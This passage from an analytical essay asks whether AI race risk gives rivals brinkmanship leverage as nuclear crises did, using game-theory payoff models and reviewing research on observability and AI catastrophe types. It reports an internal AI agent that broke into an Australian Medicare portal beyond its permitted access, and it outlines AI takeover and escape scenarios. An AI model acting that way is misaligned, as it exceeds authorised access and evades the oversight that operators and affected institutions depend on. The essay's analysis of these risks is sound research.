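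The biases Pauly and McDermott describe can also work against leverage. A leader who overestimates his control will underestimate the danger and feel less need to yield. A leader who mistakes an accident for a deliberate attack may strike back. Pauly and McDermott accept that leaders who try to exploit emotion often misjudge its effect, as Nixon did.

### Which conditions the crises met

| Condition | Cuba, 1962 | Secret alert, 1969 | October 1973 |
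|---|---|---|---|
| Conceding beats mutual firmness | Yes, with American promises making it easier | Doubtful for Hanoi | Yes; Moscow only had to stay out |
| Visible risk | Yes, but not the danger aboard B-59 | Barely | Yes |
| Rises in steps | Mostly, with sudden jumps on 27 October | Yes, but nobody responded | One large step |
| Falls after a concession | Yes, over several weeks | Never tested | Yes, within days |
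| Partly controlled | Yes, but less than the leaders wanted | Yes, but with hazards Nixon had not planned | Yes, but perhaps not by the president |
| Legible demand | Yes | No | Yes |

The rival gave way in 1962 and 1973, when it knew what Washington wanted and was able to agree. In 1969 the demand was unclear and Hanoi had strong reasons to refuse. Three cases cannot show which condition mattered most, but they suggest that some can be met quite loosely. In 1962 and 1973, fear appears to have been enough without an accurate estimate of the risk, because both sides already believed that a war between them could destroy them. Lebow and Stein (1995) note that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, emphasised leaders' uncertainty and their worry about escalation.

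Control was poor in all three cases, which was part of what made the threats believable. But the American government could still end the danger, because it commanded the ships and bombers it was using and could recall them once it had what it wanted. The rival had good reason to expect that it would. A comparison with AI should therefore focus on whether a rival would believe in the danger at all, and whether giving way would end it. It doesn't need precise odds or a perfectly graduated danger, since nuclear crises had neither.

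## Would a rival in an AI race rather concede than keep racing?

In 1962 and 1973 Soviet leaders could give way and still be safe, because what they gave up mattered much less to them than avoiding a nuclear war. Giving way in an AI race could mean pausing while the rival goes on to build superintelligence. The risk of catastrophe gives leverage over a party only if that party expects to do better by pausing alone than by racing alongside its rival. That depends on how bad a catastrophe would be and on how much more likely it becomes when two parties race instead of one.

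### A model with two racers

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. Two rivals each decide whether to race or pause. Winning the race is worth 1 to a party, and losing is worth −1. A catastrophe lowers each party's payoff by *D*, whoever causes it. Its probability is *p*₁ if only one party races and *p*₂ if both do. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe.

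| What happens | A party's payoff | If *D* = 15, *p*₁ = 5%, *p*₂ = 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| It races and its rival pauses | (1 − *p*₁) − *p*₁*D* | 0.20 |
| It pauses and its rival races | −(1 − *p*₁) − *p*₁*D* | −1.70 |
| Both race | −*p*₂*D* | −1.80 |

Conceding here means pausing while the rival races. It is better than joint racing only if

(*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D* > 1 − *p*₁.

A party deciding whether to concede would weigh the extra harm it expects from a second racer against what it expects to lose by letting its rival win.

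If a second racer adds no danger, *p*₂ equals *p*₁ and the left side is zero. Conceding is then never better than racing, even if *D* is a million, so a rival cannot use the danger as leverage.

When the two probabilities are equal, *D* determines which game the parties are in. If *p*₁ is 5%, racing alone is better than a joint pause as long as *D* is below 19. Each party then wants to race whatever the other does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *D* is above 19, the game is a stag hunt, in which each party would rather pause if it were sure the other would too, but would still race if the other raced.

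Chicken needs two things at once. Each party must want to race if the other pauses, which requires *p*₁*D* to be less than 1 − *p*₁. Each must also want to pause if the other races, which requires (*p*₂ − *p*₁)*D* to be more than 1 − *p*₁. Both can hold only if *p*₂ − *p*₁ is greater than *p*₁. In other words, two racers must be more than twice as dangerous as one. Even then, the game is chicken only for a middle range of *D*, as these figures for a *p*₁ of 5% show:

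| *p*₂ | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Both pause regardless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | *D* below 19 | *D* above 19 | Never | Never |
| 8% | *D* below 19 | *D* from 19 to 31.7 | Never | *D* above 31.7 |
| 12% | *D* below 13.6 | Never | *D* from 13.6 to 19 | *D* above 19 |

The example in the first table, with *D* at 15 and *p*₂ at 12%, is therefore just barely a game of chicken. If its rival keeps racing, a party that concedes loses 1.70, which is 0.10 less than if it raced. If it races and its rival pauses, it gains 0.20. It should concede only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to keep racing.

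### Could two racers be more than twice as dangerous as one?

If each of two projects had an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one would escape would be 9.75%, which is slightly less than double because both would sometimes escape. Independent accidents alone therefore cannot produce a game of chicken between evenly matched rivals. Competition would also have to make each project slightly more dangerous. For example, if racing raised each project's risk from 5% to 6.2%, the combined risk would reach 12%.

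Competition probably does add some danger. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race gives states a reason to move resources from research on controlling AI to research on making it more capable. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, points to OpenAI, which disbanded its "Superalignment" safety team in May 2024 after the team's leaders resigned. Neither paper estimates how much danger competition adds.

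Adding up the two projects' risks also assumes that the loser's project could still cause a catastrophe. The usual argument for racing is that the first superintelligence would give its owner complete dominance. An owner with that much power could presumably shut down every other project, so only the winner's system would pose a risk. Haste would then have to more than double the risk by itself for the race to be a game of chicken. Belief in complete dominance therefore makes chicken less likely, even though it also makes losing more frightening.

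In one case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-maximising firms can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, so two firms that start level and race create exactly the danger that one of them would create alone.

Fudenberg and Koh find that at low levels of danger, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate levels both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. In one of their numerical examples, a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never slows. The leader earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had kept racing. Their formulas give 0.40 to each of two firms that are level with each other and stay in step with safety.

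When the danger is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A leading firm then gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, because the danger stops growing until the rival catches up. This is the closest the model comes to a concession, and the leader gives up only its head start.

Fudenberg and Koh also describe how two firms can use the shared danger to sustain joint restraint, if each threatens to respond to any cheating by racing forever. Both firms face the same threat, so neither gets anything from the other that it does not give in return.

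### Rivals with unequal chances or stakes

The doubling rule assumes evenly matched rivals. A party that expects to lose anyway has less reason to keep racing. If *D* is still 15 and *p*₁ is 5%, a party with a one-in-five chance of winning if both race does better to concede once *p*₂ passes about 7.6%, well short of double *p*₁. Its stronger rival would keep racing even if *p*₂ were 12%.

A party also concedes more readily if losing would hurt it less. If the harm from losing were 0.5 instead of 1 for both parties, conceding would become the better choice at a *p*₂ of about 9.7%.

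The parties may also disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be. If *D* is 10 for one party and 15 for the other, and *p*₂ is 12%, the first party does better to race whatever the second does. If the second party knows this, it does better to concede, even if the first has underestimated the danger.

None of these changes matters if a second racer adds no danger. Dropping out then makes a party no safer, so it should stay in if it has even a small chance of winning, unless racing costs too much.

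A could demand a concession other than dropping out of the race. Suppose A offers to pause as well if B makes a trade concession that lowers B's payoff by 0.5. B would much rather lose 0.5 than 1.80, so a modest demand can satisfy the first condition even where a demand to drop out does not. But B also has to believe that A would pause, and with *D* at 15, A would gain 0.20 by continuing to race alone after getting the concession.

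### The argument for a stag hunt

Several writers have challenged the common claim that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. An August 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses nearly the same payoffs as the model above. It assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk of catastrophe is the same with one racer as with two.

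Under these assumptions, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the probability of catastrophe passes 1/(1 + *D*), where *D* is how bad catastrophe is relative to how good winning is. This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post concludes that an agreement not to build superintelligence could be feasible even if no one believes disaster is likely.

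The crossover is the point at which a party would stop racing if it were sure its rival had stopped. Nobody loses the race in that case, so the crossover does not depend on how bad losing would be.

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion. They argue against racing using the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a technology that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival might start a war to stop the project, and that the few people controlling a successful one might overthrow their own country's democracy.

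They call the result a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed figures match this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They therefore think an agreement could work even if compliance checks were far from perfect.

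Under the same assumptions, the risk of catastrophe gives no leverage over a rival. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, equal to human extinction. A state with this view gains nothing by conceding, because conceding makes the worst case certain, while racing only risks it. In their example, a state estimates a 10% risk of losing control of its superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers these outcomes equally bad, so it takes the smaller risk and races.

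Some people would rather concede than risk human extinction. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. A government that shared his view would be vulnerable to brinkmanship, provided that conceding reduced the danger.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), is a more detailed attempt to map the possibilities. Their model has two states, one of which may be ahead, and each either races or pauses. A state that pauses may still win, but more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. If the winner raced, the risk is 15%. The model produces four "strategic worlds":

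- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause, because catastrophe would be so costly that racing is not worth it.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe.
- **Trust:** both prefer a joint pause but will race if they expect the other to.
- **Subversion:** the leading state pauses and the lagging state races, hoping to overtake it.

Their published formulas can be applied to two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with little doubt about the technology. The states are in Preemption if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, in Trust from there to about 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. One racer creates a risk of about 12% and two create 15%, which is far less than double.

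None of the four worlds is a game of chicken, in which each state would pause if its rival raced and race if its rival paused. In the formulas for these worlds, if catastrophe does any harm, a state that would pause against a racing rival would also pause against a pausing one. Subversion looks most like a concession because the leader pauses while its rival races, but the leader would have paused whatever the rival did, so the rival's racing did not cause the pause.

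The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite data showing that 38% to 51.4% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes, and an earlier survey that gave a combined 31% chance of bad or extremely bad ones. These surveys asked how dangerous advanced AI is, but a state deciding whether to concede needs to know how much danger a second racer adds. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers who wrote it work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

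Two RAND studies also find that enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. According to Tan's summary, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, finds that joint restraint becomes stable once the expected harm from an AI acting against human interests exceeds the advantage of being first. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do everything a human mind can.) Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) finds that cooperation could become possible when his model includes cumulative risks such as misuse.

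A commentary in Fortune (2026) also argues that a stag hunt describes global AI competition better than a race does, but for a different reason. In its account, the benefits of cooperating include avoiding mistakes, such as escalation caused by overestimating the other side's threat, as well as avoiding a loss of control.

### The argument that fear of losing outweighs fear of ruin

Tan disagrees that a large enough catastrophe would restrain the racers. In his model, the party that deploys AGI first gets the prize if the system is safe, and the follower gets little or nothing. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same ruin. The expected loss from ruin appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a party compares them, and its size has no effect on the decision to deploy first.

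Suppose the prize is worth 5, deployment costs 1, ruin means a loss of 100 and the system has a 90% chance of being safe. The leader can expect 4.5 − 10 − 1 = −6.5, and the follower −10. Deploying loses on average, but it loses less than letting the rival deploy. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this is true the "suicide region". It widens as the loss from ruin grows, because more prizes fail to justify the risk but no party becomes less eager to be first. The Lowy Institute has published the same argument for general readers and concludes that the danger of mutual destruction no longer deters anyone.

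Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a state that doesn't strike first keeps the peace as long as its enemy also expects retaliation. The more destructive a war would be, the more reason the state therefore has to wait. A party that waits in Tan's AI race gets no such protection.

A party is less likely to concede if it believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, then by its own estimate letting the rival go first adds ten percentage points to the risk of ruin. If ruin is a loss of 100, avoiding that added risk is worth 10, so the party would rather deploy first even if the prize were worthless. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and argues that the heads of leading AI companies have reasoned this way. A rival that raised the danger to make such a party concede would only make it more determined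 to win.

Tan's result conflicts with the stag hunt less than it appears to. He compares deploying first with watching the rival deploy, which assumes the rival is certain to race, and in a stag hunt the best response to such a rival is also to race. The disagreement is about whether a joint pause is available. Tan says Abraham and colleagues describe the moment before a race begins, and that once it is under way, each side assumes the other will accelerate.

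In a stag hunt, fear of losing raises the amount of trust that a pause requires. In the two-racer model, if *D* is 30 and both probabilities are 5%, a party should pause only if it is at least 63% sure that its rival will. If losing the race were three times as bad, it would have to be at least 78% sure.

### Which game the evidence favours

Public support for a slowdown is weak evidence of which game the parties are playing. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call to pace AI development. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and chicken, both sides prefer a joint pause to joint racing, so a competitor in any of these games could sincerely support a pause. The games differ in what a party would do if it were sure its rival had paused, or sure its rival would keep racing.

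If developers would pause against a rival who was certain to race, some of them should have dropped out as alarm grew. Tan observes that competition between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, just as researchers were warning more loudly about AGI. This is only weak evidence against the game of chicken as a model, since governments may not have believed the warnings. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. They also argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American developers could not win by frightening China out of the race, because China has not entered it.

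Whether a party would pause if it were certain its rival had paused depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is. According to the forum post, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more. By the post's calculation, anyone who believes that, and thinks a catastrophe would be more than nine times as bad as victory would be good, is in a stag hunt and would pause too. A government that puts the chance near zero is in a prisoner's dilemma and would keep racing.

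Roussel and colleagues believe governments are taking the danger more seriously, and cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries then set up. But Rendall and colleagues describe the Trump administration as determined to remove regulatory barriers to winning the race, which suggests the trend can reverse.

On balance, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both fit the AI race better than Kluth's game of chicken does. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, follows convention in matching capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and brinkmanship to chicken.

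The argument that an AI race is not a game of chicken would weaken if the loser could still cause a catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues admit that their model leaves out the possibility that a losing state might still build its own superintelligence. If that can happen, evidence that several uncontrolled systems are much more dangerous than a single system would matter more for leverage than another estimate of the overall risk. Even so, the party most likely to give way would be one already far behind, and its dropping out would do little to slow the leader.

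## Can a rival see how much risk an AI developer is running?

Even if a second developer in the race made catastrophe far more likely, a competitor would drop out only if it believed this. Brinkmanship depends on how likely a rival's system is to cause a catastrophe, which nobody can observe directly. An outsider has to infer it from how capable the system is and how carefully the rival is building it. Because capability and care can have opposite effects on the risk, a very capable system with strong safeguards may be less dangerous than a weaker one whose developer skipped the tests.

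### What governments could see of nuclear danger

Outsiders can estimate the size of a nuclear arsenal. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, put China's arsenal at about 600 warheads, on the way to 1,500 by 2035. China was never a party to New START, the now-expired treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, so such estimates do not depend on a treaty.

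Rivals can also see signs that a government is making its nuclear forces more dangerous, such as ships leaving port and bombers taking off. Some of this visibility came from choices that governments made for other reasons. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, give the example of long-range missiles and satellite launch rockets, which the superpowers deployed in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s they had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while the civilian space programmes kept their rockets above ground, so outsiders could tell the two apart.

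Leaders on both sides of the Cold War did not know the probability of nuclear war, but they had seen nuclear tests and knew what the weapons would do to a city. An AI developer's rival may first need convincing that an AI catastrophe is possible at all.

### Why AI projects are hard to watch

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a state would have to spot a rival's bid for dominance in time to sabotage it. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises the proposal and describes four obstacles to doing this. A state trying to judge how dangerous a rival's project was would face the same obstacles.

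Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest things for governments to track, but they may not show how far a rival has got. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model designs and better ways of learning from data could matter just as much. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek built it with much less infrastructure and money than American companies used for their leading models, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

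Progress may also come in bursts. A laboratory could make a breakthrough and use it, or lose control of it, before a rival clearly understood what had happened. In the most extreme scenario, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a fast takeoff, the jump to superintelligence takes minutes, hours or days.

Many organisations develop frontier models, often at several sites each. Arnold counts at least a dozen such laboratories in the United States, with more in Europe. He thinks China can monitor its rival more easily, because security at American companies is lax and China's closed political system makes its own laboratories harder to infiltrate. Chinese companies that publish their models openly give the United States some help. If he is right, China can judge the danger of an American project better than the United States can judge a Chinese one.

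Spying on a rival can make matters worse. An agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also steal its methods, so the laboratory's government has reason to treat any spying as theft. Arnold adds that a government might spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's hypothetical cases, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips, conclude that it is racing ahead and launch sabotage, when China was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. In another, they miss a powerful new model design and do nothing. The same errors would undermine brinkmanship, because a rival will not yield to a danger it overlooks and may attack if it greatly overestimates the danger.

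Arnold is mainly concerned with capability. How careful a developer is would probably be harder to observe, because care leaves even fewer traces. If a company cut its safety testing from two months to two weeks, its data centres would look the same from outside.

### The arms-control "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses are so similar and so intertwined that an inspector could not check whether a state was keeping an agreement without also learning its military or commercial secrets. The nuclear industry is much more specialized, so an inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency who visits a power station learns little about the country's tanks and aircraft. An inspector of a large AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, its training data and how its owner uses it.

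Vaynman and Volpe are writing about military competition. It is hard to tell military from civilian AI, but this matters less if the fear is loss of control, because a civilian system can escape control too. Secrecy is still a problem, because a developer might have to reveal how its system worked to prove to a rival that the project was dangerous, and that would help the rival build its own.

They are more optimistic than Arnold about observing capability. They assume that private companies will keep leading the field, that commercial incentives will keep breakthroughs fairly public, and that the leading powers will reach important milestones at nearly the same time. They also mention DeepSeek, but as evidence that Chinese companies can keep up despite American export controls.

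Both readings of DeepSeek are reasonable. Everyone could see R1 once it was released, but few people had expected it. A competitor can therefore see a rival's products clearly but know little about the work that leads to them. Yet some of the danger arises during that work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) highlights the risks of developing and testing increasingly capable models internally.

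### How well developers know their own risk

OpenAI's experience with its GPT-6 Astra model shows that a developer may struggle to measure even capability. The company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses it if it can do either of two things:

- find unknown security flaws in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help
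- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, that the model did meet the threshold. For the 25 days in between, even the people with full access to Astra did not know whether it met the threshold, and a rival government had only their public statements to go on.

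The threshold also describes what a model could do with the right tools and access. The chance of a catastrophe depends on whether the model gets them and on how well the safeguards hold. So even OpenAI's firm conclusion in September did not give a rival a probability of catastrophe to respond to.

Developers can also be slow to learn what their systems have done. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

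OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review that covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, and reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. OpenAI has since apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and before Australian lawmakers.

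The Australian government had not noticed the breach either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay, but also said investigators would look into why government systems had failed to detect the intrusion (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI had sent its warning to a general inbox that staff checked only once a day (The Straits Times, *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*). Staff found it about 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email.

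This incident was minor compared with a catastrophe, and a larger one might be harder to miss. But it shows that a rival can expect to learn little on its own. OpenAI had the agent's records and may still have needed nearly eight weeks to find the breach in them. The portal's owner learned of it only because OpenAI contacted them.

### Putting a number on the danger

Prominent people in AI have nonetheless given numerical estimates of the danger. *We’re all going to die?* (Gunitsky, 2026) lists some estimates that circulated in September 2026. The head of alignment science at Anthropic put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. People also cited figures of 10–20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, 20% from Musk and 10–25% from Amodei.

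Gunitsky, a political scientist, objects that people who give these figures confuse risk with uncertainty. Risk has known odds, as in a lottery, but he thinks threats to human existence are uncertain because there are no past cases from which to work out the odds. He accepts that people can give a percentage, as long as everyone understands that it expresses how confident they feel. Treating it like lottery odds, he says, creates an "illusion of precision".

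The lack of reliable odds for an AI catastrophe doesn't rule out leverage, since Kennedy and Khrushchev had no reliable odds of nuclear war in 1962 either. Uncertainty becomes a problem for leverage when the two sides hold very different beliefs about the risk and no evidence can settle which is right.

Suppose A, from the earlier example, believes that its AI project carries a 10% risk of disaster and tells B so, but B believes the risk is 1%. B would gain 5 if A yielded and lose 95 in a disaster. By B's estimate, standing firm is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 95 = 4, only 1 less than if there were no danger, so B stands firm. If B accepted A's figure, standing firm would be worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 95 = −5, and B would yield. A cannot raise the risk further to persuade B, because 10% is already A's limit.

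B also has good reason to doubt A's figure. A benefits if B is frightened, so it might claim 10% whatever it believed. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that AI companies have strong incentives to play up what the technology will do, because this attracts investment. A government that fears sabotage has an incentive to play it down. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not it is true, so it is a serious problem that the people with the best information have reasons to distort it.

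*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a method meant to make estimates of extreme AI risks less arbitrary. Some people write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, including what would cause them and what might limit them. Others then act as underwriters, judging how likely and how costly each event would be, as an insurer would. Separating the two roles is meant to guard against both complacency and overreaction. According to the paper's abstract, the method cannot remove deep ambiguity. A rival that distrusted the people using it could still reject their estimate.

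### Does seeing more make a race safer?

In a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a race can become more dangerous when competitors know each other's progress. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, describes this model and changes two of its assumptions.

In the 2016 model, each competitor has a capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety work slows the competitor down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The competitor with the highest performance always wins. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

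A close race is dangerous because it leaves the leader little room for safety work. Suppose two competitors know each other's capability, and each thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. The one behind would cut its safety work almost to nothing if that would let it win, so the leader can stay ahead only if its own safety work, *s*, is no larger than its lead. If the lead is 0.9, the leader can set *s* at 0.9 and the risk of disaster is 10%. If the lead is 0.1, the risk is 90%.

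Competitors who could not see each other's capability would not know whether the race was close. They would be more careful in a close race than competitors who could see, and less careful in a lopsided one. Armstrong and his co-authors found that when competitors are hostile enough to each other, the harm from knowing that a race is close usually outweighs the benefit of knowing that it is lopsided, so public knowledge of capability raises the overall risk.

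Emery and colleagues object that real races are less predictable than the 2016 model assumes. In their model, a competitor with slightly better performance is only somewhat more likely to win, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much difference a small lead makes. The 2016 model is the extreme case in which decisiveness is infinite, so any lead guarantees a win. When decisiveness is moderate, competitors gain less by cutting corners on safety, and those who can see that they are far apart in capability put more into safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is then often safer than secrecy, although competitors who are close together still take large risks.

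They also drop the assumption that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. The more the loser's system contributes to the danger, the riskier the race becomes, partly because the loser is often a weaker competitor that cut more corners to keep up. Each competitor also has less reason to invest in safety when the outcome depends on the other's precautions as well.

The two papers therefore disagree about publicity mainly because they disagree about how reliably a small lead wins, which nobody has measured for AI. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the collection, favours openness for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states are unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it.

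The information in these models is about capability, and no competitor uses danger to demand anything. The models still matter for leverage because a developer that wants to show how dangerous its project is will usually have to show how advanced it is. A rival that discovers it is close behind may cut its own safety work instead of yielding. If it discovers it is far behind, it may give up, but because it expects to lose, whether or not the leader's system is dangerous.

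Leaving a rival uncertain also has dangers. Emery and colleagues think the United States put speed ahead of safety in building the first atomic bomb partly because it did not know how far Germany's bomb program had progressed.

### Ways to make the danger visible

Developers already publish some of what a rival would want to know. When they release a model, they usually issue a system card, which reports test results on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, described the model's Critical rating and the protections the company had strengthened as a result. But developers choose what goes into these documents and publish them when a model is ready for release, so a rival may not learn from them about internal models, such as the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

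Outside evaluators who worked inside the companies could see more. In September 2026 Amodei proposed this as part of his call to pace the frontier, and Anthropic committed to doing it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could examine models before release and observe how carefully staff handled them, which evaluators outside the company cannot do. With access to records of agents' activity, they might also catch a breach like the Australian one sooner.

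Evaluators' reports would influence a rival only if the rival trusted the evaluators. The Chinese government might doubt evaluators chosen by an American company, and American officials would probably feel the same about evaluators chosen by a Chinese one. Evaluators could give a better account of how capable and careful a developer is, but they would have no more past catastrophes than anyone else to use in calculating the odds of one.

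Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree on common standards for military AI. Members might have to build digital watermarks into their military systems or run them on distinctive hardware, and would submit to regular audits. This would help a rival tell which systems were military, but not how likely any system was to escape control. Vaynman and Volpe also admit that members would be tempted to cheat if the first state to reach artificial general intelligence could use it to eliminate its adversaries, as the people most afraid of losing the AI race believe it could.

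Actions that set back a developer's own work are better evidence of the risk it is running than its statements. When OpenAI announced in August that it could not rule out the Critical level, it also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. A company that only wanted to sound impressive would have had less reason to slow its own project, so the pause is harder to dismiss than a percentage given in an interview.

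Accidents may also persuade people of the danger who have never seen a system card. Gunitsky reports that China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and that the country's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping their test environments. Chinese officials have other reasons to present American technology as a threat, so these statements may exaggerate their private fears. But they show that a rival government can notice the danger without inspecting laboratories.

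Most of these measures work better for showing restraint than for brinkmanship. A developer normally lets evaluators in to show that it is being careful, and the more convincing their reports are, the less a rival has to fear. To gain leverage from the evaluators, the developer would have to let them watch it skip its safety tests. Their findings would then probably reach its customers, regulators and staff as well as its rival.

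## Does AI danger build up in steps that rivals can bid with?

A rival might learn from evaluators and test results how dangerous an AI project is today. Brinkmanship also requires the danger to rise gradually while the two sides bargain. AI danger could fail this condition by growing unnoticed, or by growing too fast for anyone to give way in time.

### Danger per day and latent danger

Suppose a nuclear crisis carries a 1% chance of war each day. Over 13 days, roughly the length of the Cuban missile crisis, the total chance is 1 − 0.99¹³, or about 12%. Suppose again that A and B have limits of 10% and 5%, and, for simplicity, that each holds out until the total reaches its limit. B gives way on the sixth day, and A would have lasted until the eleventh. Each day they hold out is a bid, and both know how much risk they have accepted. If war hasn't begun by the end of a day, that day's risk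 has passed, and they face no further risk from the crisis once it is over.

Now suppose an AI developer builds ten models in a row, each larger and less tested than the last. Each has a 1% chance of containing a fault that causes a disaster five years later. The total risk is almost 10%, the same as for ten days of the nuclear crisis. But the developer could finish all ten models before the first did any harm, and a quiet year after the fifth would be no evidence that the first five were safe. This kind of danger is latent, because the choices that create it come long before the harm. A rival that understood the figures could still respond, but nothing would happen to frighten it into doing so.

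The danger may also build up unevenly. There might be a threshold, such as a level of capability or of dependence on AI, beyond which disaster becomes very likely. If the threshold is equally likely to be at any of a hundred steps, each step looks beforehand like a 1% risk. But 99 of the steps are harmless and one crosses the threshold, and there may be no event that shows which one it was.

### Catastrophes that accumulate

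Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI could destroy civilisation. Under the decisive hypothesis, superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that wipes out humanity or permanently damages its prospects. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

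Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, surveillance has worn away trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Her sketch of such a decline is a zigzag line, because society partly recovers from each disruption while becoming more fragile overall. A rival watching for rising danger could mistake one of these recoveries for safety.

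Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, include accumulative collapse in a list of five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. The others are:

- a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human values
- world domination by whoever controls obedient systems
- a preventive war to stop a rival from getting there first
- a gradual takeover, in which competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions to AI systems that each do as they are told.

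They stress that these dangers could strike at different stages, including long after the first AGI. Of these, preventive war is most like a nuclear crisis, since two governments could see it approaching from day to day. The gradual takeover gives rivals the least to bid with, because handing each decision to AI would probably look like an ordinary efficiency improvement.

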